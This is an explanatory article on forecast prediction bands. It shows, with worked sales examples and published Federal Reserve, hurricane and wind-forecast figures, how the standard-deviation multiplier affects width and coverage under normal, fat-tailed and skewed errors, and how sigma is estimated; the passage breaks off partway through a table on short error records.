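# Forecast bands: how the standard-deviation multiplier trades width against coverage

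## What is a forecast band, and what does the multiplier do?

A forecast band is a range around a forecast that shows where the outcome might plausibly fall. The forecaster starts with a central path, which is one best guess for each future date, and marks off a distance above and below each point. That distance is usually a multiple, k, of the standard deviation of past forecast errors, σ, which measures their typical size. Central banks put bands around projections of growth and inflation, storm forecasters around the expected track of a hurricane, and companies around expected sales.

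Suppose a company expects to sell 100 units next month, and σ for its sales forecasts is 4. With k = 1 the band runs from 96 to 104. With k = 2 it runs from 92 to 108. The general formula is

central path ± kσ

and the width, the distance between the two edges, is 2kσ: 8 units at k = 1 and 16 units at k = 2. Doubling the multiplier always doubles the width. It does not double the share of outcomes that land inside, and how much it adds depends on the shape of the errors.

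A wider band makes a forecast harder to act on. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who wants a single target figure instead of a range. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make. Too much means high inventory costs, and too little means unmet demand and lost profit. That decision is fairly easy with a band of 96 to 104 and harder with a band of 92 to 108.

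### Errors, horizons and σ

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. If the company sells 105 units, the error is +5, which puts the outcome outside the band at k = 1 and inside it at k = 2. Dividing the error by σ gives 1.25. A band contains an outcome exactly when this ratio, ignoring its sign, is no larger than k. So the multiplier is a cut-off on errors measured in units of σ, and coverage depends on how often the size of the error exceeds it.

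The horizon, h, is how many periods ahead the forecast looks. Each horizon needs its own standard deviation, σ_h, because errors usually grow with the horizon. In *Prediction intervals*, a section of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use a "naïve" forecast that the Dow Jones index will stay at its current value of 3830. The one-step errors have a standard deviation of 22 points, and if successive errors are uncorrelated, σ_h = 22√h. With k = 1.96, the band runs from 3787 to 3873 one step ahead and from 3694 to 3966 ten steps ahead. Its width grows from 86 points to 272 because σ_h increases while k stays the same.

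Bands do not always widen as forecasts reach further ahead, though. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), which presents US central bank policymakers' forecasts, gives the typical past error for consumer price inflation as 1.0 percentage points for the current year, 1.7 for the next and 1.4 for the year after.

Those Federal Reserve figures are root mean squared errors (RMSE), and an RMSE can differ from a standard deviation. Say four past sales forecasts missed by +1, +9, +1 and +9 units. The average error is 5, so the forecasts have a bias: they run 5 units too low. The standard deviation measures the spread of the errors around that average, and comes to 4. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, with no average subtracted first, and comes to about 6.4. The two are linked by

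RMSE² = (standard deviation)² + (bias)²

which here is 41 = 16 + 25. A band of two standard deviations reaches 8 units either side of the forecast and misses both of the nines, while a band of two RMSEs reaches 12.8 and catches all four outcomes. Chatfield points out that a band symmetric around the forecast takes it for granted that the forecast is unbiased, and in that case the standard deviation and the RMSE are the same number. The value of σ also depends on whether the errors come from genuine forecasts or from a model's fit to data it has already seen.

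### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A band for a future value is a prediction interval, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a long-run average. People often confuse the two, and their widths can differ greatly.

Suppose the company's monthly sales vary around a stable average, and 100 months of records have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 4. A 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 100 ± 0.8, and a 95% prediction interval for next month's sales is about 100 ± 7.9. With 10,000 months of records, the confidence interval shrinks to about ±0.08, but the prediction interval barely changes because sales still vary from month to month however well the company knows the average.

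The Federal Reserve's bands are prediction intervals, because they concern growth, unemployment and inflation in future years, but the Fed labels them "confidence intervals". Chatfield notes that some forecasting texts do the same.

A forecast band also differs from the spread of opinion among forecasters, though the two are easy to confuse. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve's policymakers projected US economic growth for that year at anywhere from 1.1% to 2.1%, with a median of 1.4%. The typical past error for such a forecast was 1.7 percentage points, so the band around the median ran from −0.3% to 3.1%, more than three times as wide as the range of opinions. Forecasters who look at the same data tend to make forecasts that are much closer to one another than to the actual outcome.

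### Coverage and width

Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes that the forecaster says will fall inside the band. For the Federal Reserve's bands, which use k = 1, it is about 70%. If a policymaker projects 3% growth and the typical error is 1.7 points, the Federal Reserve puts the chance that actual growth lands between 1.3% and 4.7% at about 70%. That figure is based on the assumptions that uncertainty is similar to that of the previous 20 years and that the risks are balanced between high and low. The Federal Reserve asks its policymakers whether they think each assumption holds.

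Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the band. Suppose the company forecasts 100 units for each of ten months and sells 97, 103, 100, 109, 95, 101, 98, 93, 99 and 106. The band from 96 to 104 contained six of the ten outcomes, and the band from 92 to 108 contained nine. A band is calibrated when its empirical coverage matches its nominal coverage, but ten months are far too few to tell whether either band is calibrated.

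High coverage is easy to get if width doesn't matter. A band from 0 to 200 units (k = 25) would contain practically every month's figure, but the sales manager would learn nothing from it. A band from 99 to 101 looks precise but misses about four months in five if the errors follow the normal bell curve.

The usual aim is the narrowest calibrated band. This aim comes from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), who describe it in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, so a sharper band is a narrower one. They stress that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a forecaster can measure a band's width on the day of publication but has to wait for outcomes to measure its coverage.

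Gneiting and colleagues also showed why calibration alone isn't enough to judge a forecast. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, they drew a "current state" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. One forecaster knew the current state each time. The "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, but the climatological forecaster's bands were much wider. The researchers then ran the same comparison on 5,136 real two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington.

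| Forecast | Empirical coverage of the 90% band | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: knows the current state | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Simulation: knows only the long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Wind: latest observed speed, with recent errors around it | 89.2% | 7.51 m/s |
| Wind: standard time-series model | 90.4% | 6.55 m/s |
| Wind: model that tracks weather regimes and uses nearby towers | 88.4% | 5.31 m/s |

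Both simulated forecasters used a multiplier of 1.645, so their bands differ in width only because σ differs. It is 1 for the forecaster who knows the state and √2, or about 1.41, for the one who doesn't. Better information narrowed the band without reducing coverage, whereas a smaller multiplier would have reduced coverage.

The wind comparison is a little less clear-cut, because the weather-regime model has the narrowest bands and also the lowest coverage. Its low coverage might explain some of its advantage in width, but not much. If the errors were roughly normal, widening its bands by about 5% would bring coverage up to 90%, and they would still average under 5.6 metres per second, against 6.55 for the standard time-series model. The standard model's 90% bands had about the right coverage, but its 50% bands contained 55.6% of outcomes, so a model's bands can be calibrated at one nominal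 level and too wide at another.

Aiming only for the narrowest bands with the right average coverage can produce forecasts that are tighter than the true uncertainty. Gneiting and colleagues give an example in which the bands are too narrow in volatile times and too wide in calm ones. Suppose errors are normal, and half of the company's months are calm, with σ = 1, and half are turbulent, with σ = 4. Using k = 1.645 throughout gives 90% coverage in both kinds of month and an average width of 8.2 units. Using k = 2.16 in calm months and 1.375 in turbulent ones still gives 90% overall and cuts the average width to 7.7, but coverage falls to 83% in turbulent months and rises to 97% in calm ones. Most companies would presumably use k = 1.645 throughout and accept the slightly greater average width, since they most need the band to hold in turbulent months. Coverage within one kind of circumstance,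 such as turbulent months, is called conditional coverage.

The 2007 formulation is still the common one. *Local Matters* (2026), a paper on forecasts that adjust as new data arrive, aims to reach the target coverage with the smallest average width. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative and that a sharp forecast is not trustworthy if it is uncalibrated.

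### Where the multipliers come from

The most common way to pick k is to look it up in a table of the normal distribution, which gives 1.28, 1.645 and 1.96 for nominal coverage of 80%, 90% and 95%. In the sales example, these values give bands of roughly 94.9 to 105.1, 93.4 to 106.6 and 92.2 to 107.8. Chatfield wrote that most prediction intervals in practice came from formulas of this kind, and advised forecasters to check first that their errors are at least approximately normal. Errors often aren't normal. Outliers give them heavy tails, and quantities that can't go below zero and grow steadily tend to have skewed errors.

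Williams and Goodman proposed a way round the normal table in 1971. Their method lets the record of past errors set the band directly:

1. Split the past data into an early part and a late part.
2. Fit the forecasting model to the early part and forecast the late part.
3. Record the errors.
4. Move one observation from the late part to the early part, refit the model and forecast again, and so on to the end of the data.
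5. Use the resulting collection of errors to set the edges of the band.

For example, with 200 recorded errors at a given horizon, a forecaster can build a 90% band by discarding the ten lowest and ten highest errors, then adding the lowest and highest of the rest to the new forecast. This method requires no σ, no k and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The upper edge can also be further from the forecast than the lower one.

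Williams and Goodman tried this on monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. The errors looked more like a gamma distribution, which has a long tail on one side, than a normal one, so a symmetric band of ±kσ would have been too wide on one side and too narrow on the other. According to Chatfield, their results were promising.

Hardly anyone used the method. Gardner (1988) called it "so tedious that no applications since 1971 appear to have been reported". Refitting a model at every step was a lot of work for early-1970s computers. By 1998, Chatfield thought the method was due for reassessment.

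Some of the best-known bands are now based on recorded errors. The Federal Reserve sets σ to the RMSE of forecasts that government and private forecasters made for 2005 to 2024, but it still uses a symmetric band with k = 1. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* describes a band with no multiplier. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center place circles along a storm's expected track, at intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead, and size each one so that two-thirds of their own errors over the previous five years would fall inside it. The cone on the weather map is the area the circles sweep out.

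The National Hurricane Center updates the circles every year. The 2026 Atlantic cone is about 4–8% smaller than the 2025 cone. The two-thirds rule did not change, so the shrinkage comes entirely from smaller errors in the five-year record. That record moves forward by a season each year, so the errors could be smaller because forecasts improved or because a season of hard-to-predict storms dropped out of the sample.

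## How much coverage does a larger multiplier buy?

Suppose a forecaster knows σ exactly, the forecast has no bias, and future errors follow the same distribution as past ones. Real forecasters rarely know σ this well, and a misjudged σ shifts every figure below. If the errors are also normal, coverage depends on k alone:

coverage = 2Φ(k) − 1

Φ(k) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is no larger than k. A share 1 − Φ(k) of the errors lies above the band, and an equal share lies below it because the bell curve is symmetric, so coverage is 2Φ(k) − 1. At k = 1, Φ(k) is 0.8413 and coverage is 68.3%.

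| k | Width when σ = 4 | Coverage | Outcomes outside | Coverage gained per unit of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 68.3% | 1 in 3 | 48 points |
| 1.28 | 10.2 | 79.9% | 1 in 5 | 35 points |
| 1.645 | 13.2 | 90.0% | 1 in 10 | 21 points |
| 1.96 | 15.7 | 95.0% | 1 in 20 | 12 points |
| 2 | 16.0 | 95.4% | 1 in 22 | 11 points |
| 2.58 | 20.6 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 | 3 points |
| 3 | 24.0 | 99.7% | 1 in 370 | 1 point |

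The last column is the slope of the coverage curve, 2φ(k), where φ(k) = e^(−k²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at k. Moving both edges outwards by a small step adds a slice under the bell curve at each edge, with an area of φ(k) times the step. The bell curve is much lower at k = 3 than at k = 1, so the same step adds much less coverage.

The slope applies only to small steps. In the sales example, where σ is 4 units, raising k by 0.1 always adds 0.8 units of width, but it adds 4.6 points of coverage at k = 1, 1.0 point at k = 2, and less than a tenth of a point at k = 3. The table of normal multipliers in the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos shows the same pattern. Raising coverage from 50% to 55% takes an increase in k from 0.67 to 0.76, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes an increase from 1.64 to 1.96, which adds more than three times as much width.

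The later gains from a larger multiplier look better when measured in misses rather than coverage points. Cutting the misses from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10 adds 0.36 to k, cutting them to 1 in 20 adds another 0.32, and cutting them to 1 in 40 adds another 0.28. With normal errors, each halving of the misses therefore takes a slightly smaller increase in k than the one before. This pattern depends on the tails of the normal curve, which thin out extremely fast. The thin tails are also the reason for the "three-sigma rule". Experimenters who use the rule treat a deviation of more than 3σ as practically impossible, since it happens about 3 times in 1,000 (Nikulin, *Three-sigma rule*, *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*).

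### Fat tails

Errors have fat tails when very large ones turn up more often than a normal distribution allows. A common model for them is Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Its variance is 3, so dividing by √3 gives errors with a standard deviation of 1, and coverage is then

(2/π) × [k/(1 + k²) + arctan k]

with the arctangent in radians. At k = 1 this is (2/π) × (0.5 + 0.785), or 82%, against 68% for normal errors. At k = 2 it is 96%, and at k = 3 it is 98.6%, against 99.7%.

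The next table compares this distribution with two others. The first is the mixture from the earlier example, in which half of the months are calm (σ = 1) and half are turbulent (σ = 4). Here, though, the forecaster can't tell them apart and uses the overall standard deviation, about 2.9, for every month. The second is a lopsided "exponential" distribution.

| k | Normal | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Half calm, half turbulent | Exponential |
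|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 81.8% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.28 | 79.9% | 88.7% | 82.4% | 89.8% |
| 1.645 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| 1.96 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| 2.58 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

All three non-normal distributions cover more than the normal at k = 1 and less at k = 3. Fat tails improve coverage at k = 1 because the average squared error is fixed for a given σ, so a few very large errors mean the rest must be smaller. If 100 months of sales forecasts have σ = 4, the squared errors add up to 100 × 16 = 1,600. A single miss of 24 units accounts for 576 of that, which leaves 1,024 for the other 99 months, and their typical error is about 3.2 units instead of 4. A band of ±σ is therefore wide relative to the errors in ordinary months.

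The extra probability in the centre and far tails comes from the medium-sized errors in between. *Measuring intraday return-shape geometry with modified Brownian motion* (2026), which models price changes within the trading day, calls these three regions the peak, the shoulders and the tails. The paper also shows that two models can have similar kurtosis, the usual single-number measure of tail weight, but visibly different shapes. A forecaster therefore can't determine the right multiplier from kurtosis alone.

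Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that as the tails fatten towards those seen in financial markets, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation rises from 68% to between 75% and 95%. The t distribution and the calm-and-turbulent mixture fall in that range, at 82% and 77%. If the Federal Reserve's errors had either of these shapes and σ were right, its nominal 70% at k = 1 would be too low.

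Taleb (2014), in *Four Points Beginner Risk Managers Should Learn from Jeff Holman's Mistakes*, starts from a normal distribution and varies σ slightly above and below its usual value. The resulting curve is higher than the original within 0.66σ of the centre, lower from there to 2.13σ, and higher again beyond. Varying σ also slightly increases the overall standard deviation. Rescaling the curve to undo that increase, which makes the comparison fair for a band of ±kσ, moves the crossing points to about 0.74σ and 2.33σ. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is much further from normal, has crossing points at 0.63σ and 2.78σ.

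Those are the points where the density curves cross. Coverage is the area under the density within the band, so its lead over the normal grows across the peak and shrinks across the shoulders. The lead falls to zero at k ≈ 2.1 for the t distribution and at k ≈ 1.5 for the mixture. Bands at k = 1.96 have close to 95% coverage under the t distribution but only 92% under the mixture. Two standard deviations therefore give about 95% coverage for some fat-tailed distributions and not others, and a forecaster would need to know the shape of the errors to tell which.

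Fat tails also make it more likely that an outcome outside one band is outside a much wider one. With normal errors, fewer than one in a million of the outcomes outside a 3σ band are also outside a 6σ band. With the t distribution, about one in seven are. Far out in the tail of this distribution, the miss rate is roughly proportional to 1/k³, so each halving of the miss rate requires multiplying k by about 1.26 and adds more width than the one before.

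### Skewed errors

Suppose the company has standing orders that keep sales from falling more than 4 units below the forecast, while an occasional large order can push them far above it. The exponential distribution is a simple model for this. It starts at zero, trails off to the right, and has a mean equal to its standard deviation, σ. Subtracting the mean gives errors that average zero, never go below −σ and have no upper limit.

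For k of 1 or more, the lower edge of a symmetric band sits at or below the smallest possible error, so every miss is above the band and coverage is

1 − e^−(1+k)

which gives 86.5%, 95.0% and 98.2% at k = 1, 2 and 3. At k = 1.96 it gives 94.8%. A forecaster who checked only the total would conclude that the band was calibrated at 95%, and would be nearly right. But a normal band at that level should have 2.5% of outcomes above it and 2.5% below. This one has 5.2% above and none below. A manager who stocks up to the top of the band would run out about twice as often as expected.

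At k = 2 the band runs from 92 to 108, but sales never fall below 96, so the lowest 4 units of the band are also wasted. A band from 96 to 108 would have the same 95% coverage with a width of 12 units instead of 16. Williams and Goodman's method avoids this waste by setting each edge separately.

### Guarantees for any shape

A forecaster who doesn't know the shape of the error distribution can still calculate a minimum coverage. In the earlier example of 100 monthly sales forecasts, the squared errors add up to 1,600. Each month that misses by 8 units (2σ) or more adds at least 64 to that total, so at most 1,600/64 = 25 months can miss by that much. At least 75% of outcomes therefore fall within 2σ, whatever the shape of the distribution.

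The general argument has the same steps:

1. Let Z be the error divided by σ, so that the average of Z² is 1.
2. Let p be the share of outcomes where Z is at least k in size, on either side.
3. Those outcomes contribute at least p × k² to the average of Z², and the others can't contribute less than zero.
4. So p × k² ≤ 1, and p ≤ 1/k².

With a multiplier of k, coverage is at least 1 − 1/k². This is Chebyshev's inequality, though *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) traces it back to Bienaymé in 1853, fourteen years before Chebyshev. The guaranteed coverage is zero at k = 1, 90% at k = 3.16 and 95% at k = 4.47.

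The floor can't be raised without further assumptions, because some distributions have exactly that coverage. At k = 2 the worst case is a company whose forecasts are exactly right in three months out of four and miss by just over 8 units in the rest. That could roughly describe a wholesaler with steady sales and one big customer who sometimes orders a month early or late. But most companies would also have some errors between zero and a large miss.

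Ruling out patterns like this gives a much better floor. Most error distributions have a single peak, meaning that the curve never falls on the way up to the peak and never rises after it. For these, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, published in 1980, puts coverage at no less than

1 − 4/(9k²)

for k above about 1.63. The guarantee is 88.9% at k = 2, against Chebyshev's 75%. At k = 3 it is 95.1%, and Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, treats this as the general form of the rule: with a single peak, at most 5% of outcomes lie more than 3σ from the mean. That is a good deal weaker than the 0.3% for normal errors. Below 1.63 the formula changes to 4/3 − 4/(3k²), which gives 52% at k = 1.28, and the guarantee again disappears at k = 1.

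The 4/9 comes from what a single peak does to the worst case. Misses can't pile up just past the edge, because the curve would have to rise again to form the pile. The nearest thing to a pile is a spike of perfect forecasts at the centre plus a flat spread of errors out to some distance cσ on each side. A flat spread of that kind has a variance of c²σ²/3, so for the total variance to equal σ² it can hold only 3/c² of the outcomes. A fraction 1 − k/c of those lies outside the band. The share of misses is then

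(3/c²) × (1 − k/c)

which is largest at c = 3k/2, where it equals 4/(9k²). In the sales example at k = 2, two-thirds of the months are exactly on forecast and the others are spread evenly between 88 and 112 units. One in nine months falls outside the band from 92 to 108. Gauss had proved the 4/9 result in 1823 for bands centred on the peak, three decades before Bienaymé's more general inequality. Vysochanskij and Petunin's contribution was to let the centre be somewhere else.

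Pukelsheim notes that the inequality holds around any centre, provided σ is the root mean squared distance from that centre, which for a forecast band is the RMSE. This matters because forecasts may not be centred on the peak or the mean of what happens. The derivation of Chebyshev's inequality also needs only the average squared error. But the ordinary standard deviation doesn't guarantee the same coverage if the forecasts are biased. In the earlier example of four biased forecasts, a band of two standard deviations caught only half of the outcomes, below the supposed minimum of 75%.

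Both inequalities also need σ to be finite. Some fat-tailed distributions, such as the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, have no finite variance. The standard deviation of past errors then tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, so the guarantee has no fixed σ to refer to. If σ is finite but estimated from a short record, the inequality holds for the errors in that record but not necessarily for the next error.

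Even when the coverage guarantee holds, all the misses may fall on the same side of the band. Ion and colleagues give 1/(1 + k²), a result due to Cantelli, as the largest possible share of outcomes above the upper edge for any shape of error. At k = 2 that is 20%, compared with 25% for both sides together. If the errors have a single peak, the figures are 8.9% and 11.1%. A manager who worries only about running out of stock can ignore sales below the band, but this lowers the worst-case share of misses only slightly.

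Ion and colleagues also cover bands with unequal sides, because they work in part on manufacturing, where the limits for an acceptable product often aren't centred on the average product. For a total width of 4σ, a symmetric band guarantees 75% coverage whatever the shape of the error distribution. A band that reaches 1.5σ below the forecast and 2.5σ above guarantees only 69%. With the exponential errors above, however, this shift raises actual coverage from 95.0% to 97.0%, while the opposite shift lowers it to 91.8%. A lopsided band is therefore worth using only if the forecaster has good reason to believe the errors lean one way.

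The table below gives the multiplier that a symmetric band needs for each target.

| Target coverage | Normal | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Half calm, half turbulent | Exponential | Guaranteed, single peak | Guaranteed, any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.30 | 2.11 | 3.16 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 1.84 | 2.26 | 2.00 | 2.98 | 4.47 |
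| 99% | 2.58 | 3.37 | 3.19 | 3.61 | 6.67 | 10.00 |

The guarantees require much wider bands. In the sales example, a 95% Chebyshev band is about 36 units wide, against 16 for the normal one. If the errors are normal, the Chebyshev band misses about eight outcomes in a million, and even with the t distribution it covers 99.6%. Gardner nevertheless used Chebyshev multipliers for business forecasts. The single-peak guarantee is more practical, with a band about 24 units wide, and its one extra condition is plausible for most series.

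The multipliers for the four specific shapes are fairly close at 95%, ranging from 1.84 to 2.26. At 99% they range from 2.58 to 3.61, with the normal distribution's the smallest. A forecaster who uses 2.58 for a 99% band would get about 97% or 98% coverage with any of the other three shapes, so there would be two or three times as many misses as planned.

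## Which standard deviation should be multiplied?

The coverage figures so far are for a known σ, but forecasters have to estimate it from past data. Some use the spread of the series itself, or of its changes from one period to the next. Others fit a model to past data and use its residuals, which are the gaps between the model's values and those same data. Still others use out-of-sample errors, which come from forecasting outcomes that were not used to fit the model. People call all of these "the historical standard deviation", but they can differ by a factor of two or more.

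### The spread of the series

Suppose the company's monthly sales vary independently around a stable 100 units, with a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster always predicts 100. Each forecast error is then that month's deviation from 100, so the right standard deviation to multiply is that of the sales themselves. Month-to-month changes have a larger standard deviation, 4√2 or about 5.7, because each change contains two months' noise. A band of ±1.96 × 5.7 would cover 99.4% of outcomes instead of 95%.

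Now suppose each month's sales equal the previous month's plus a random step with a standard deviation of 4 (a random walk), and the forecaster predicts no change. The right σ for one month ahead is the standard deviation of the monthly changes. The standard deviation of the sales figures themselves over 100 months would typically be about 16, four times too large, and it keeps growing as the record gets longer.

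*Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, a paper on stock control, distinguishes the variability of demand (its fluctuations around the mean) from uncertainty (the spread of the forecast errors). Companies that confuse the two hold the wrong amount of spare stock.

The two can differ in either direction. In *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain how the Federal Reserve measures its past errors. The table gives some of their figures for 1996 to 2015, in percentage points, using forecasts made in the fourth quarter.

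| | Standard deviation of the series | RMSE, same year | RMSE, next year | RMSE, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 1.8 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 2.2 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 2.41 |

For a same-year unemployment forecast, the standard deviation of the series is about 14 times the typical error. Three years ahead, the typical error is at least as large as the standard deviation, and Reifschneider and Tulip conclude that such forecasts have no predictive power. That conclusion is slightly harsh, because the standard deviation is measured around the average of those same 20 years, which no forecaster knew in advance.

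### What a misjudged σ costs

Suppose the true errors are r times as spread out as σ suggests. A band that reaches k of the forecaster's standard deviations then reaches only k/r of the true ones, and with normal errors

coverage = 2Φ(k/r) − 1

| r | k = 1 | k = 1.645 | k = 1.96 | k = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 1.1 | 63.7% | 86.5% | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| 1.25 | 57.6% | 81.2% | 88.3% | 96.1% |
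| 1.5 | 49.5% | 72.7% | 80.9% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 58.9% | 67.3% | 80.2% |

A 10% error in σ has a fairly small effect on coverage. When the true σ is twice the estimate (r = 2), a nominal 95% band misses about one outcome in three instead of one in twenty, and a nominal 99% band misses one in five instead of one in a hundred. Multiplying k by r would restore the coverage, but a forecaster who knew r could correct σ directly.

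### Why residuals are usually too small

A straight line fitted to two months of sales passes through both points, so its residuals are zero. Any band based on those residuals has zero width, but the forecast for the third month could be badly wrong.

The same thing happens more mildly with longer records. In a linear regression with n observations and p estimated coefficients, the average squared residual is about σ²(1 − p/n), where σ is the true noise. The average squared forecast error is about σ²(1 + p/n), because the estimated coefficients are slightly off. So

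r = √[(n + p)/(n − p)]

With 50 months and 3 coefficients, r is 1.06 and a nominal 95% band covers about 93.5%. With 20 months and 5 coefficients, r is 1.29 and coverage is 87%. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n is a standard correction, but it only partly fixes the problem, raising coverage in the second case to 92%.

*Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) attributes the poor coverage of standard intervals to this kind of uncertainty about a model's parameters. Chatfield considers this uncertainty a minor problem once there are more than about 50 observations, and gives several other reasons why bands are too narrow.

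**The model may be wrong.** Analysts often try many models and keep the one that fits best, which makes the fit look better than it is. Chatfield describes neural networks that he and Faraway fitted to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers. The standard deviation of the one-step errors was typically about twice as large on the test data as on the training data. Networks with more parameters fitted the training data better, but the ratio was even larger for them.

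Chatfield also cites a study by Draper of ten economic models that predicted the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their intervals often differed widely, and none contained the actual price. Analysts normally count only the uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which Draper estimated made up only about 20% of the overall variance. That makes r about √5, or 2.2, so a nominal 95% band would cover about 62% of outcomes if errors were normal.

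**The inputs may need forecasting too.** Suppose the company's model predicts that sales rise by 2 units per degree of temperature, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 4. The analyst fitted the model to recorded temperatures but must use a forecast for next month's. If that forecast has a standard error of 2 degrees, it adds an error in sales with a standard deviation of 4. The combined standard deviation is √(16 + 16), or 5.7, so a nominal 95% band based only on the residuals covers 83%.

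**The errors may not be normal.** Short records often contain no examples of rare large errors. Suppose the company's errors usually have a standard deviation of 3, but one month in 50 has an error of 24 units. The true σ is 4.5, yet about two-thirds of 20-month records contain no such error and give an estimate of about 3. With that estimate, a band at k = 1.96 still covers 93% of outcomes, because the large errors are rare. At k = 3, 2.3% of outcomes fall outside the band, more than eight times the planned 0.27%.

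**The world may change.** Chatfield's examples are the sudden shifts in many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War. Forecasters can also mismeasure the current state of the economy, which *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) lists as another source of persistent errors.

The textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos nevertheless treats the spread of the residuals as a good estimate of σ for one-step forecasts. But in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), Hyndman reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may cover only 71% to 87% of held-out outcomes. With normal errors, that coverage corresponds to r between about 1.3 and 1.85.

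Models can also make σ too large. Tulip and Wallace (2012), in the Reserve Bank of Australia paper *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts*, point out that a model may use too little information. Central bank staff read news and business surveys that a small model leaves out, so their forecasts may be more accurate than the model's.

### Residuals against out-of-sample errors

The obvious fix is to measure σ on out-of-sample errors. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, note that these errors reflect random variation, misestimated parameters and a wrong model, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate each effect separately. The method also works for forecasts based on judgement, which have no in-sample residuals. But the resulting σ can't account for changes that haven't happened yet.

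In *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) found that residuals usually beat out-of-sample errors, which seems to contradict this advice. They tested three standard forecasting models and four ways of turning past errors into a range of likely outcomes on 14,407 monthly series of 27 years each. They scored each range on its width and its distance from the outcome. Residuals did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

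However, they took only the shape of the distribution from the residuals and rescaled it to the model's estimate of σ_h, which already allows for the number of coefficients and the horizon. The test also suited residuals. With 312 months of data and 5 coefficients, r is below 1.02 by the formula above, so the residuals needed little correction. The out-of-sample record was 72 errors shorter, and its oldest errors came from models fitted to only about 72 months, which probably forecast worse than the final ones.

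The result helps companies with long records and simple models, since reconstructing out-of-sample errors can take much more computing time. For ARIMA, one of the three models, the time rose from about 1 second per series to more than 3 minutes. A company that has kept its old forecasts avoids this extra computation. I would not extend the result to neural networks or to short records, where r can be much larger.

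### Correcting for bias

If past forecasts were too low on average, a forecaster can shift the band up by the mean past error and use the standard deviation around that mean, as Lee and Scholtes recommend. The forecaster can also leave the band where it is and use the RMSE. In the earlier example of errors of +1, +9, +1 and +9, both bands contain all four outcomes at k = 2, but the shifted band is 16 units wide and the RMSE band is 25.6.

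Shifting the band assumes that the bias will continue. In the Federal Reserve data, fourth-quarter forecasts of the Treasury bill rate three years ahead were too high by an average of 1.49 percentage points. The RMSE was 2.41, so the standard deviation around that average is √(2.41² − 1.49²), or 1.89. If errors are normal, coverage at k = 1 is as follows.

| Band | If the bias continues | If the bias disappears |
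|---|---|---|
| Forecast ± 2.41 | 67% | 80% |
| Forecast − 1.49 ± 1.89 | 68% | 55% |

The RMSE band is wider but much safer. The Federal Reserve uses RMSEs and does not shift its bands to correct for the average past error. Reifschneider and Tulip defend this choice by arguing that forecasters learn from their mistakes, and that much of the average error over any 20 years reflects rare events such as the 2008 financial crisis. The average error for growth three years ahead was −0.88 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in their test. Their case is weaker for interest rates, which forecasters had been overpredicting since the mid-1980s.

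### Short records

Suppose the forecaster has n past errors, which are normal and independent, and shifts the band by their mean. The next error differs from that mean for two reasons:

1. The next error has its own noise, with variance σ².
2. The mean of n past errors is itself uncertain, with variance σ²/n.

The total variance is σ²(1 + 1/n). The forecaster also has to replace σ with an estimate, s, from the same n errors. Dividing by s instead of σ turns the normal distribution into a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. The multiplier becomes

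k = t(n − 1) × √(1 + 1/n)

where t(n − 1) is the cut-off from that distribution for the chosen coverage.

| Past errors | Multiplier for 80% | Multiplier for 95% | Actual coverage at k = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.68 | 3.04 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2.37 | 91% |
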